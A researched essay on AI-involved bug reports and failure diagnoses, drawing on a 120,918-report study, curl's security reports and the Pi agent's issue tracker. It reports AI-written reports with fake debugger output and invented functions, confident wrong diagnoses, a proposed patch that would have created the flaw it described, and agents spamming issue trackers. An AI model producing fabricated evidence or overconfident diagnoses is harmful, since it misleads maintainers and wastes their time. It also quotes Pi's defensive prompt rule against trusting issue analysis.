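Hu and colleagues found clearer differences in style. The engineers found the model's answer more readable in 58% of cases. But they marked 66% of the models' answers as redundant, usually because those answers offered several alternative solutions, compared with 4% of the human answers. Offering several alternatives also makes accuracy hard to score. If a reply to a failure report lists five possible causes and the fourth is right, a grader who looks for the true cause will mark the reply correct, but the user still doesn't know what happened.

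All these models are out of date. The strongest public models in December 2026 include GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and such models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. GPT-3.5 could neither open a link nor run the code it suggested. Current models routinely do both, though they still can't read a log that nobody has given them. We can't use the 52% figure to estimate how often today's models get an ordinary programming question wrong.

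### Why a failure report is harder to answer

A question about how to sort a list in Python contains nearly everything needed to answer it. A model can answer from its training, and anyone can test the result. But when someone writes that Codex has deleted their home folder and asks why, they have left out most of what matters: the commands the agent ran, the version, the permission settings and whether a sandbox was on.

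A model that had read only Matt Shumer's post about his deleted files could have blamed a vague prompt, a mistyped path or a faulty cleanup script as easily as the HOME mistake that OpenAI later described. Diagnosis is a different task when the model has the log. When Claude diagnosed the wiped Mac in December 2025, it could see the command that had wiped the machine.

Da Silva and colleagues give some evidence that such details matter. Among questions about frameworks and libraries, where the setup and version often matter, code was the only supporting material in 79% of those where ChatGPT's answer was least similar to the accepted one, and in about 60% of those where it was most similar. The other questions in the most similar group more often included output or error messages as well. For questions about a programming language itself, the gap was smaller (78% against 72%).

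One of their cases closely resembles a failure report. A user clicked "log out" in a web app and stayed logged in. The accepted answer explained that the app's two halves were running under different addresses, localhost and 127.0.0.1, so the browser wasn't saving the session cookies properly. The models mostly suggested checking the setup and the sign-out options, which was reasonable advice but missed the cause. Part of the relevant code was behind a link that neither model could open.

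Some newer benchmarks supply the missing context. According to *ReConMem* (2026), CodeAssistBench uses real GitHub issues, and before each conversation the test software fetches a specified version of the project's code for the model to search. This helps when the fault is in the project's code, but not when it is in one user's settings or in something an agent did once on one machine.

When a failure report has little detail, the best first reply is often a request for the log. Kabir and colleagues evaluated one answer per question, and in a test of that kind a request for more information earns no credit. People who paste a report into a chatbot and post its reply also tend to get an answer rather than a question, and the maintainers of Pi, an open-source coding agent, have complained of wrong diagnoses in their issue tracker.

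### What agents leave out when they write to each other

MoltBook is a social network where AI agents write the posts and comments. *What Software Engineering Looks Like to AI Agents?* (Huo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,968 of its technology posts from early 2026 with 5,211 opening posts from GitHub Discussions, the forum section of GitHub projects. The GitHub posts came from 35 large projects, with at most 150 recent posts from each. A language model sorted all the posts by theme, and human reviewers accepted 88 of the 100 labels they checked from each site. A program searched the posts for signs of concrete detail, such as code formatting and version numbers.

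Among posts about debugging, 11.6% on MoltBook had a code block, compared with 48.0% on GitHub. Environment details, such as a version number or the platform, appeared in 18.9% of the MoltBook posts and 62.3% of the GitHub posts. The MoltBook posts also included steps to reproduce a problem less often.

A typical MoltBook post on debugging recommends grouping crashes by root cause and asks whether others sort them by frequency, severity or lost revenue. The advice is sensible enough, but the post doesn't mention any particular crash, so a maintainer could do nothing with a bug report written that way.

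Part of the gap comes from the two sites rather than from who writes on them. People usually go to GitHub Discussions because something has broken, and Huo and colleagues acknowledge that the site encourages posts structured like bug reports. Many MoltBook agents had no failure to describe. The snapshot also covers only a few days in January 2026. Huo and colleagues treat the GitHub posts as human-written, although they collected the most recent ones up to March 2026, when some users were surely posting AI-written text.

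So the comparison shows what agents write when nothing in particular has gone wrong and nobody needs an answer. An agent that files a report from the machine where the failure happened can copy the exact commands and version numbers, so its report could be more complete than one an upset user types from memory. But a complete report can still be inaccurate, and the program that Huo and colleagues used would count an invented version number the same as a real one. Only maintainers' verdicts show whether AI-involved bug reports describe real defects.

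### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model guessed on instead of saying it didn't know, out of all those it did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 ran at maximum effort and Carbon at high effort, so the settings may explain some of the difference, but probably not a gap as wide as 4% to 59%.

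A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong, because the questions it got right are not in the calculation. The rate of wrong replies on a forum would also depend on how often the model knows the answer, and on what people do when it admits that it doesn't. Suppose they post every answer except the admissions. If the model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly and guesses wrongly on a share *g* of the rest, then

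share of posted replies that are wrong = (1 − a) × g / (a + (1 − a) × g)

If a model knows 90% of the answers and answers 59% of the remaining questions wrongly instead of declining (g = 59%), about 6% of its posted replies are wrong. If it knows only 40% of the answers, as might happen when failure reports come without logs, 47% are wrong. With g at 4%, a model that knows 40% of the answers would get only about 6% of its posted replies wrong, because it would decline most of the questions it couldn't answer.

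These values of *a* are invented, and *g* may well differ for failure reports. AA-Omniscience tests knowledge of facts, but no model could have learned in training what caused a deletion on a stranger's laptop. A model that readily admits it doesn't know a date might still offer a cause for the deletion, because a plausible one is easy to construct from the user's description. A model with web access might also find the vendor's explanation and not need to guess.

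## What 120,918 bug reports show about AI-written reports

*Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares bug reports that involved AI with reports that showed no sign of it, using maintainers' public decisions about whether a report describes a real defect. It covers 120,918 reports filed with 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. The AI-involved reports contained more of the information maintainers need, but maintainers did not confirm a larger share of them once the comparison accounted for project and date.

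### How the researchers sorted the reports

Liu and colleagues started from the 100 most-starred software projects on GitHub in each of eight programming languages. They kept the 376 that were still active and had 500 to 4,000 issues in the period, then picked 100 of these at random and added the Linux kernel. A language model, GLM 5.3, separated the bug reports from feature requests and support questions.

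The same model sorted the AI-involved reports into "AI-discovered" (AI noticed the bug first), "AI-assisted" (AI helped a person who had run into the bug) and "suspected" (maintainers thought a model had written the text). All other reports went into "Other", including those whose authors used AI but never mentioned it. GLM 5.3 also read the maintainers' replies and marked each report as valid, invalid or uncertain.

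A second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, labelled the whole collection again using the same instructions, and three human reviewers settled the cases where the models disagreed. The reviewers also checked 500 issues that GLM 5.3 had classed as bug reports and agreed with every label. But for AI's role and the verdicts, they mostly checked disagreements, so a mistake both models made would usually have stayed in the data.

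*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often agree when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that high agreement between models may only reflect a shared bias. The risk is greatest for a rare label. If both models had wrongly labeled 0.5% of the reports without AI involvement as AI-involved, about 600 of the 3,000 reports that Liu and colleagues counted as AI-involved would be mistakes. The actual number of mistakes is probably lower, because the model had to quote supporting text for any label that required explicit evidence.

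### Growth since 2024

AI-involved reports made up 0.7% of bug reports in 2024, 1.9% in 2025 and 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. In September 2026 alone they reached 11.1%. They also spread across more projects. The five projects with the most AI-involved reports received 71.2% of them in 2024 and 22.3% in 2026, when 99 of the 101 projects received at least one. AI-discovered reports grew fastest, from 23 in 2025 to 372 in the first nine months of 2026.

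A model wrote most of the text in only some of these reports. Liu and colleagues could identify what AI had done in 2,084 of the AI-assisted reports. AI diagnosed the problem in 55.7% of them, proposed a fix in 42.0% and helped write the report in 32.9%. That last group, about 690 reports, includes those that a model only translated or edited.

The total number of bug reports stayed roughly level while the AI share grew. By contrast, *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) found that the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) rose after 2025 across 294 widely used projects, while the projects accepted a smaller share of them and completed fewer issues. Bug reports may not have increased in the same way, or Liu and colleagues could have missed an increase because they excluded projects with more than 4,000 issues, including any that AI-written reports had pushed past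 that limit.

The share of maintainers' replies that involved AI rose from 0.07% in 2024 to 0.31% in 2025 and 3.40% between January and September 2026. These figures cover replies by AI bots, about two thirds of the total, and replies in which a maintainer acknowledged using AI. Five projects produced 63.6% of the AI-involved replies in 2026, so the average is a poor guide to a typical project. Liu and colleagues did not measure AI use in replies from ordinary users, who write many of the answers on support forums.

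### More complete, but no more often valid

Liu and colleagues measured completeness by checking each report for seven elements: a summary, the affected component, the conditions that trigger the problem, steps to reproduce it, what happened, what should have happened, and the software environment. A report counted as high quality if all seven were concrete enough for a maintainer to investigate without major assumptions. By that standard, 50.70% of AI-involved reports were high quality, compared with 33.77% of the others.

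Some of this gap arises because people who use AI file more of their reports in certain projects and in recent months. Liu and colleagues therefore compared reports only within the same project and the same quarter, and then averaged the differences:

adjusted gap = sum of n × (AI-involved rate − other rate) / sum of n

where n is the number of AI-involved reports in each project and quarter. The adjusted gap is 8.72 percentage points, about half the original one. AI-involved reports also lacked fewer of the seven elements, by 0.47 per report on average. Even so, a quarter of them had no usable steps for reproducing the bug.

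| AI's role | Reports | High quality | Valid | Invalid | Undecided | Valid, as share of decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered | 396 | 56.3% | 25.5% | 12.1% | 62.4% | 67.8% |
| AI-assisted | 2,508 | 50.0% | 32.5% | 20.6% | 47.0% | 61.2% |
| Suspected | 96 | 45.8% | 22.9% | 36.5% | 40.6% | 38.6% |
| All AI-involved | 3,000 | 50.7% | 31.2% | 20.0% | 48.8% | 61.0% |
| Other | 117,918 | 33.8% | 29.2% | 27.8% | 43.0% | 51.3% |

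Among decided reports from the same project and quarter, the share that were valid was 0.37 points lower for AI-written reports than for the others, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The overall shares in the last column, 61.0% for AI-written reports and 51.3% for the others, don't account for project or quarter.

An invented example shows how a ten-point gap can vanish when reports are compared within each project. Suppose maintainers confirm 80% of all reports in one project and 40% in another, whether or not AI was involved. If AI users send 80 of their 100 reports to the first project and 20 to the second, and everyone else sends 20 of 100 to the first and 80 to the second, maintainers will confirm 72% of the AI-involved reports and 48% of the others.

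For AI-assisted reports, the adjusted difference in validity is +0.39 points, with a 95% interval from −3.1 to +4.7, so the result doesn't rule out a modest effect.

Judging by these figures, a complete report is still a sign of a real bug. Across all decided reports, maintainers confirmed 60.3% of high-quality reports, 48.9% of medium-quality reports and 38.1% of low-quality reports. After adjustment, AI-involved reports were high quality 8.72 percentage points more often, medium quality 4.04 points less often and low quality 4.68 points less often. At those confirmation rates, the extra completeness should raise validity by only about 1.5 points, a gain too small to detect in data this noisy.

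*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that complex writing is associated with a better chance of publication in scientific papers written without a language model, but with lower merit in papers written with one. *Copilot or Culprit?* doesn't show whether the same has happened to bug reports, because Liu and colleagues estimated a single link between completeness and validity for all decided reports, and about 98% of those had no known AI involvement.

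Among AI-involved reports with a verdict, the valid share rose by 4.89 points per quarter after adjusting for project and AI's role, or nearly 50 points over the ten quarters after the first. AI-involved reports could therefore have been worse than the others in 2024 and better in 2026, even with an average gap near zero. But Liu and colleagues estimated this trend only for AI-involved reports, and the others may have improved as well. The undecided share of AI-involved reports also grew, from 43.15% in 2024 to 52.19% in 2026, so the improvement applies to a shrinking share of them.

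### Bugs that AI discovers often get no verdict

Maintainers confirmed 101 of the 396 AI-discovered reports (25.5%), rejected 48 and left 247 undecided. The confirmation rate was 10.92 percentage points lower than for other reports in the same project and quarter. Among decided reports, the adjusted difference in validity was −3.73 points, with an interval from −13.3 to +6.3, so AI-discovered reports may be about as accurate as the rest.

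Fewer than a fifth of these reports received a reply from a maintainer within 30 days. Projects closed 160 of them within 90 days, but 96 of those had no clear verdict and 71 had no comments. Liu and colleagues suggest that maintainers see little reason to investigate when no user has been affected and nobody is there to answer questions. About half of the AI-discovered bugs were found by reading source code and only 14% by using the software. This fits the explanation, but Liu and colleagues did not test it.

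Maintainers took an average of 0.46 more actions, such as running a test or examining code, on AI-assisted reports than on comparable reports. They also asked for missing information slightly more often, even though the AI-assisted reports were more complete. Liu and colleagues think maintainers had to ask whether statements came from the user's own observation or from the model.

Two reports of problems found by AI illustrate how little readers can infer about a report's accuracy from its presentation. In March 2026, a user told the OpenSSL project that Claude had found a check for missing encryption keys written the wrong way round. A maintainer recognised a copy-and-paste error and promised a fix and a test. In January 2026, Browser-use, a project that lets AI agents operate a web browser, received a report with ten security findings from a tool running Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to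 the report, several agents had already reviewed the findings and removed false positives. One finding depended on an attacker controlling a web address that was actually a fixed value in the code, and the project rejected the findings.

Maintainers cited incorrect technical claims, including false assumptions of this kind, 14.44 percentage points more often when rejecting AI-discovered reports than when rejecting other reports. The exact size of that difference is uncertain because the data include only 48 rejected AI-discovered reports.

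### Which uses of AI go with confirmed bugs

Liu and colleagues also asked whether it matters what people use AI for. They fitted a statistical model to the 68,773 reports with a verdict, allowing for project, quarter, AI's role, how the bug was found and how complete the report was. The results are odds ratios, where a ratio of 2 means the odds double. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen.

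The odds of confirmation were 2.25 times as high for reports that used AI to reproduce or test the bug, 1.42 times as high for those that used it to diagnose the problem, and 1.05 times as high for those that used it to write the report. If a report would otherwise have a 50% chance of confirmation, these ratios correspond to chances of 69%, 59% and 51%. The interval for report writing runs from 0.78 to 1.41, or from 44% to 59% in the same example. AI-written text is therefore weak evidence of whether a bug is real, although a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

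These are associations, and selection could explain some of them. Users who ask a model to build a test case may drop the report if the bug doesn't appear, whereas users who ask only for better wording don't get that check.

Maintainers rejected 23.53% of the explicitly AI-generated reproducers (the code or steps supplied to demonstrate a bug), compared with 5.14% of the others. Only 34 reproducers were explicitly AI-generated, so the first figure means eight rejections, but the difference is still statistically significant. This doesn't contradict the odds ratio for reproduction, which concerns whether the bug exists, because a real bug can come with a faulty reproducer.

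Maintainers rejected or corrected 32.65% of the technical claims and 33.76% of the proposed fixes even in reports they had confirmed as valid. Anyone who collects causes of failure from confirmed reports without reading the replies will collect many wrong ones.

Liu and colleagues then filed 53 reports of AI-discovered bugs. They found the bugs by fuzzing, feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs until something breaks. A person reran every reproducer on the latest version, colleagues reviewed each report, and the submitter answered the maintainers' questions. Maintainers confirmed 37 of the reports, rejected two and had not decided on the other 14. That confirmation rate, about 70%, is far above the 25.5% for AI-discovered reports in the main data. But fuzzing produces a failing input before the report is written, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from fuzzing and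 how much from human checking.

### Why maintainers reject reports in general

People filed invalid bug reports long before they had chatbots. In *ISSUELIGHTER*, Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 520 issues that users had opened from August 2025 onwards in the Python projects pandas, scikit-learn and mypy, and judged 257 (49.4%) invalid. They did not separate reports by AI use, so the causes they identified are for invalid reports in general, whether or not AI was involved.

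The most common cause by far was that the user misunderstood how the software was supposed to behave, which happened in 97 cases. In 26 cases nobody could reproduce the problem, and in 24 the fault was in another project. In another 24, the user asked for something the software could already do, and 15 reports contained too little information to understand. The remaining 71 had causes such as requests outside the project's scope and bugs that a newer version had already fixed.

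The share of invalid reports depends heavily on what researchers count. *Automated Root-Cause Subclassification and No-Code Fix Generation for Invalid Bug Reports* (2026) used maintainers' labels to find invalid reports for the Brave web browser. After excluding some labels, it counted 4,463 of 38,789 closed reports as invalid, about 12%.

Ran and colleagues used their list of causes to build IssueLighter, an agent that assesses a report by installing the software, running code and checking the documentation. With GPT-5, it matched the researchers' verdict in 96.2% of 442 test cases. GPT-5 scored 78.5% when it had the same criteria but only the text of the report, which is usually all that a human reader of a forum thread has. A version that could run commands but lacked the list of causes and the procedures for each type of issue scored 76.5%. The researchers derived the causes partly from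 the test reports, so accuracy on other projects may be lower.

### What the labels and verdicts miss

Many people who use AI don't say so. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) studied 1,779 pull requests that maintainers had marked as "AI slop", meaning low-value AI-generated work. Only 13.9% of the contributors had disclosed AI use at the start, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. Asking for disclosure doesn't solve the problem. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) looked at eight scientific Python projects that ask for disclosure and found a median disclosure rate of 4.56% of pull requests in 2026. The paper treats such rates as a lower limit on actual AI use.

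The "Other" group in *Copilot or Culprit?* must therefore contain AI-involved reports, which weakens the comparison. If AI was involved in 25% of reports when Liu and colleagues could identify 8.3%, about 18% of the "Other" group would be AI-involved, and any difference between AI-involved and human reports would appear about a fifth smaller than it is. This error is tolerable if people who disclose AI use write reports of the same quality as people who hide it.

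Reports that disclose AI use probably don't represent all AI-involved reports. Someone who explains how a model helped is likely to have taken more care in general, so the results probably make AI-involved reports as a whole look better than they are. Consistent with this, maintainers confirmed only 38.6% of the suspected reports that had a verdict. But there were only 57 of these, and the maintainers who suspected AI may have judged them more harshly for that reason. Changes in disclosure could also distort the growth figures. If more projects began asking about AI in 2026, part of the rise since 2024 comes from people disclosing AI use more often.

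Maintainers also make mistakes. While reviewing their agent's errors, Ran and colleagues found four reports that maintainers had wrongly closed as invalid. They resubmitted the evidence, and the projects accepted fixes in all four cases. That is about 2% of the rejected reports in the test, and the agent may have missed others. Maintainers may wrongly reject work by AI agents more often. For *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), researchers reran 23 rejected code changes by coding agents, and six delivered the promised speed-up. They also caution that an accepted change may not deliver what the agent claimed.

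Some rejections have nothing to do with whether a claim is true. Raskin and colleagues found 117 pull requests that maintainers said they rejected just because the work looked AI-generated. In Liu and colleagues' data, a report counts as invalid if a maintainer rejects it as a duplicate or for breaking the project's submission rules, even when the bug is real. Projects that ban AI-written reports therefore make those reports look less accurate than they are.

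The word "confirmed" can be just as misleading. The curl project's confirmation rate fell below 5% before recovering to about 16% by April 2026, but it covers only security vulnerabilities, not ordinary bugs. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) classes 36 of 45 AI findings as ordinary bugs.

Nearly half of the AI-involved reports had no verdict. If none of those described a real defect, 31% of all AI-involved reports would be valid; if all of them did, 80% would be. For the other reports, the range is 29% to 72%. The finding of equal validity applies only to reports that maintainers judged, and maintainers may have chosen the ones that were easiest to check.

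The selection of projects matters most for research on agent failures. The limit of 4,000 issues excludes trackers as large as Claude Code's, which had received 32,769 by March 2026 (azkore, 2026, *Claude Code Issue Tracker*). The sample includes some frameworks for building AI agents, but most of its projects are ordinary software, in which the same input usually reproduces the same fault. An agent that deletes a folder once, however, may not do it again when a maintainer tries the same prompt.

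A report classed as invalid can also describe real harm. A maintainer could reply to a report of a deleted home folder that the user had given the agent full access and the software worked as intended. Liu and colleagues would count that report as invalid, although the user lost the files and the event is still an incident.

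## What maintainers report: curl, Pi and threads full of generated comments

Some maintainers have described how AI-written reports changed within one project and how a bad report misleads the people who work on it, which an average over 101 projects can't show. The longest account comes from Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and runs in phones, cars and game consoles. His figures cover security vulnerabilities, not ordinary bugs.

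### curl's security reports

In earlier years about one in six of curl's security reports described a real vulnerability, but by early 2026 only one in 20 or 30 did. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, took these estimates from a talk Stenberg gave at FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, had put the rate at about 5% for the first half of 2025. Three or four people looked at each report, often for half an hour each and sometimes for much longer. If each person took half an hour, the team spent at least nine hours per real vulnerability when one report in six was genuine, and at least 30 hours when one in 20 was.

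One report from May 2025 described an attack through HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. It included a demonstration of the attack and debugger output, but the output was fake and the function the report named did not exist in curl. Stenberg says he wasted far too much time on it.

AI-written reports could explain anywhere from a small part of the decline to all of it. In July 2025 Stenberg classed about 20% of the year's submissions as obvious "AI slop". If none of those reports were genuine, the other 80% had a confirmation rate of about 6% (5 / 80). But he suspected that AI had written some of the other bad reports too, and in slides from after curl's reward programme ended, he put slop at 30–70% of submissions. At 70%, the remaining reports would have had a confirmation rate of 17% (5 / 30), about the same as the earlier rate of one in six.

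Until the end of January 2026, curl paid between $500 and $10,000 for a vulnerability, depending on its severity. It stopped because rewards give people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems, according to a curl document quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. At the same time, curl moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, called the move a mistake, and curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March without restoring the rewards.

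| Period | Rewards | Where people sent reports | Volume | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | Less than half the 2025 rate | About one in six |
| First half of 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| Three weeks in December 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | 9 a week | 2 of 27 |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Lower | At least one report |
| April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About 8 a week | 15–16% |
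| July 2026 | No | Closed | None | None |

The December figures come from the 13, 20 and 27 December 2025 issues of *Daniel's week*, Stenberg's email newsletter. The April rate of one report every 20 hours comes from the 18 April 2026 issue. Four days later, Stenberg (2026) announced the recovery to 15–16% in *High-Quality Chaos*.

By October, Stenberg (2026) was describing curl's problem as "high volume, high quality" in *ignore the slop*. Invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, and reporters often included a working demonstration of the flaw. The project had received hundreds of reports in the preceding months, and he thought AI had played some part in every one.

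But most people who sent these reports had still not found a vulnerability. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports earlier in 2026 described what the team calls "just a bug". The team confirmed another 15–16% as vulnerabilities, so nearly 60% described a real defect, close to the valid share of decided AI-involved reports across the 101 projects. The rest included duplicates and complaints about documented behaviour.

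### Rewards, routes and better models

Curl ended the rewards and changed the route at the same time, so the February figures can't separate the two effects. On 4 February Stenberg posted that ending the rewards "may not make much difference". On 12 February he told his subscribers that the number of reports had fallen, although slop had already reached the new inbox. By 25 February the flow had "dried out substantially", and he wondered whether slop senders just hadn't found the new address yet.

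The return to HackerOne in March was a rough test of that idea, because curl accepted reports there again but no longer paid rewards. On 13 March Stenberg thought it was far too early to draw conclusions. In the issue of 20 March, he wrote that obvious slop was still less frequent than before the rewards ended. The move to GitHub therefore can't be the only reason slop declined.

Ending the rewards could have discouraged junk reports, but it gave nobody a reason to find more real flaws. In April, curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate and confirming about three times as large a share of them, so it was confirming roughly six times as many vulnerabilities per week. The reward programme had produced 81 genuine vulnerabilities between 2019 and July 2025. In 2026, curl had confirmed 81 from all sources by 18 November.

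Better tools are the most likely cause of that growth. When a user on social media asked what curl had done to improve the reports in March, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Developers from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Wireshark and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend. Curl's decision about its rewards can't have improved reports to the Linux kernel. Projects that don't pay for reports can also be flooded with them. At FOSDEM, an audience member described a 600% increase at a project that had never paid rewards.

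Greater use of AI doesn't by itself explain the recovery in the confirmation rate. Stenberg wrote in late December that reporters almost always used AI, and he wrote much the same in April, when the confirmation rate was about twice as high. The December rate is uncertain, since a true rate of 15% would produce two or fewer confirmations in 27 reports about one time in five. But the December rate and the 5% rate earlier in 2025 together suggest that the tools got better and people used them differently.

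Nobody can link the improvement to a particular model, because reporters rarely tell curl which one they used. We also don't know how much slop would have remained if curl had kept paying. Ending the rewards may well have removed some of it in February and March, before better tools reached most reporters.

The way people submit reports greatly affects how many arrive, whatever their quality. Curl's maintainers closed their reporting form for all of July 2026 to get some rest. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) reports that only one person tried to get around the closure, by writing to his private address. Other security teams he belongs to took no break, and the number of reports they received hardly fell. A researcher who knew only curl's monthly totals might wrongly conclude that it had become much safer in July.

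A second break in the data came on 26 October. Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that people now submit vulnerabilities of low or medium severity as public GitHub issues, and only serious ones stay private on HackerOne. More than 90% of submissions in recent years were below the "high" level, so anyone who counts only HackerOne reports will wrongly conclude that submissions collapsed.

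### Asking reporters whether they used AI

Curl tried to identify AI-written reports by asking the people who sent them. According to *Open source project curl is sick of users submitting AI slop vulnerabilities* (2025), Stenberg announced in May 2025 that the project would ask the sender of every suspicious report whether AI had found the problem or written the text, and would ban people who sent slop. He added the question to the submission form. It worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they had used AI.

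Answering honestly invited suspicion, and reporters lost nothing by lying. Banned users could open a new account the next day. HackerOne lowered users' reputation scores for bad reports, but that mattered little to someone who had just joined. Stenberg also tried shaming people publicly, which helped a little.

By autumn 2026 the question about AI would have been useless even if everyone had answered truthfully, because Stenberg estimated that the answer would always have been yes. He now asks reporters to write the first paragraph themselves and to explain in a few sentences what the problem is and what harm it does. He argues that someone who can't do that doesn't understand the flaw well enough to report it. He also wants a reproducer. A model could write the paragraph as easily as it could answer the question, but the team can test a reproducer regardless of who wrote it.

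Stenberg estimates AI use from his own reading of the reports. He looks for excessive politeness, perfect English, headings in title case, lists of three bullet points and great length. The longest report in one December week was 736 lines. In April he added a better clue: several people now send nearly the same detailed report, which he thinks would not happen if each had written it alone. Nobody has tested how often he is right about individual reports, and people are generally poor at recognizing AI-written text.

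### How a wrong diagnosis spreads in Pi's tracker

Pi is a coding agent, so its issue tracker is one place where people report an agent's failures. Its maintainers also use Pi to develop Pi. They give it an issue and ask it to reproduce the problem, read the code and propose a fix. *Building Pi With Pi* (Ronacher, 2026) describes how AI-written issues interfere with this process.

AI-written issues usually start with a real observation. A user sees something fail, pastes the failure into an agent and has the agent write the issue. The agent rewords the observation and adds a guess at the cause, steps that supposedly reproduce the failure, references to code that looks related and a plan for the fix. Ronacher describes these issues as 5% human and 95% machine-generated. He writes that their conclusions are wrong more often than not but always sound confident, and that he would rather have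 no diagnosis at all.

The maintainer's agent, Pi, then reads the whole issue and treats the wrong diagnosis as evidence, because it is confidently worded and its code references look plausible.

Suppose Pi crashes when a user reopens an old session. The user knows only the command and the error message about a malformed session log. The user's agent guesses that the function that reads logs is too strict, and it names that function in the issue. The maintainer's Pi opens the function, confirms that it crashes on a malformed log, and proposes making it more tolerant. Everything Pi checked was true, but the fault is in the code that wrote the malformed log.

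Agents do make this kind of mistake. Ronacher writes that if you tell an agent about a malformed session log, it will often add a more forgiving reader, then a fallback and a test for each. The correct fix is almost always to make sure Pi never writes such a log.

To guard against bad diagnoses, the maintainers start these investigations with a command called /is. It contains the instruction "Do not trust analysis written in the issue" and tells Pi to verify the behaviour independently and work out its own explanation from the code. Ronacher says this doesn't fully work, because the user's agent has already turned a narrow observation into a much larger set of hypotheses.

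The instruction works only if Pi can tell the analysis from the observation, which is often impossible in a rewritten issue. For example, the claim that crashes began after an update may be something the user noticed or something the user's agent assumed. Pi also still has to read the suspect passages, which affect where it looks first. If the rewrite left out the exact error message, Pi can't recover it from the issue.

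Ronacher's solution is to ask users only for the command they ran, what they expected, what happened instead, and the exact error or log. If a model helped them understand the problem, they can put its explanation in a separate comment. This wouldn't stop all the bad issues, because some people don't know they have filed an issue. Ronacher traces part of the spam to OpenClaw agents and to add-on instructions that seem to encourage agents to create issues.

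Specialists with strong models get wrong diagnoses too. In spring 2026, someone with access to Anthropic's model Mythos scanned curl's code and sent the project a list of five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, Stenberg and his colleagues agreed that one was a vulnerability. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already covers, and one was an ordinary bug. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities, of which curl accepted five. One finding had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

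Curl's team caught that error because they knew why the code was written as it was. A reader outside the project would have seen a detailed finding with a patch attached and couldn't have told from the text that it was wrong. The OSS-Scanner findings also show how bug reports differ from incidents. Stenberg notes that AI tends to find bugs that no user has ever run into. A researcher can conclude from a growing number of such reports that the tools are getting better at searching, but can learn very little about how often users come to harm.

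### What self-selected accounts can establish

In May 2026, Stenberg praised the quality of curl's reports, while Ronacher wrote that some of Pi's AI-assisted submissions were good, none were excellent and most were just bad. Both can be right, because curl's reporters are looking for flaws in code that they can run and test, whereas many of Pi's are users who ran into a problem and asked a model to write it up. In the 101-project data, too, confirmation was much more strongly associated with using AI to reproduce a bug than with using it to write the text. We can't tell from these two projects which experience is more common.

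Maintainers whose trackers have hardly changed have little reason to write about it, so the published accounts are not a random sample. Stenberg called his survey of other projects "unscientific". He asked on Mastodon, a social network, whether others saw the same trend, and published the names of projects where the answer was yes. He doesn't report how many people said no. The answers show that the trend reached more than twenty projects, but not what share of projects it reached.

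Accounts like these are better evidence of how a problem happens than of how often it happens. One careful description of Pi following a wrong diagnosis is enough to show that the problem exists, and other maintainers can check whether it happens to them. But Ronacher didn't link to particular issues because he didn't want to embarrass anyone, so outsiders can't check how often the diagnoses were wrong or how often Pi followed them.

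Stenberg's history of curl is stronger evidence than most. The same team judged the reports throughout, and it publishes closed reports, including invalid ones, so others can check its verdicts. He also reported the improvement after complaining about slop for more than a year, so he probably wasn't just looking for confirmation of his views. But by November the team had become stricter and was rejecting some far-fetched problems that it would once have accepted as low-severity vulnerabilities, so the late 2026 rates look a little worse than they would have under the old rules.

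Maintainers are less reliable when they make predictions. On 13 March Stenberg thought the main AI tools had found most of what they could in curl, and he expected life to return slowly to normal. Five weeks later he was getting a new report every 20 hours.

### Replies from strangers

A bad reply causes different problems from a bad report. Someone who reports a failure has usually seen something happen, but someone who replies with a model's answer may know only what the thread says about the case, and can still persuade later readers that the question is settled.

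Connor Tumbleson, who maintains Apktool, a program that takes Android apps apart, describes two kinds of AI-written reply. In the first, a new account posts a vaguely relevant comment on an issue, and weeks or months later somebody edits it to add an advertising link. Tumbleson (2025) learned to recognise the usernames and deleted the comments on sight. A researcher who collected such a thread in its first week would see a bland but ordinary comment that might later be turned into spam or deleted.

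Tumbleson came across the second kind while searching for help with a "page not found" error on GitHub's web hosting service. Several answers in the thread sounded as if a language model had written them, and one restated the problem before offering a solution. He believes people post these answers to help. He is torn about them because many support questions are simple and already answered in the documentation, and a model may answer those well enough.

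By May 2026 Tumbleson was less patient. He describes a typical thread as a vague complaint that something doesn't work, followed by machine-written guidance from an account with no connection to the project. There are so many of these posts that maintainers consider turning off their notifications, and those who do find out about real problems later. He also misses getting four-sentence bug reports that go straight to the flaw.

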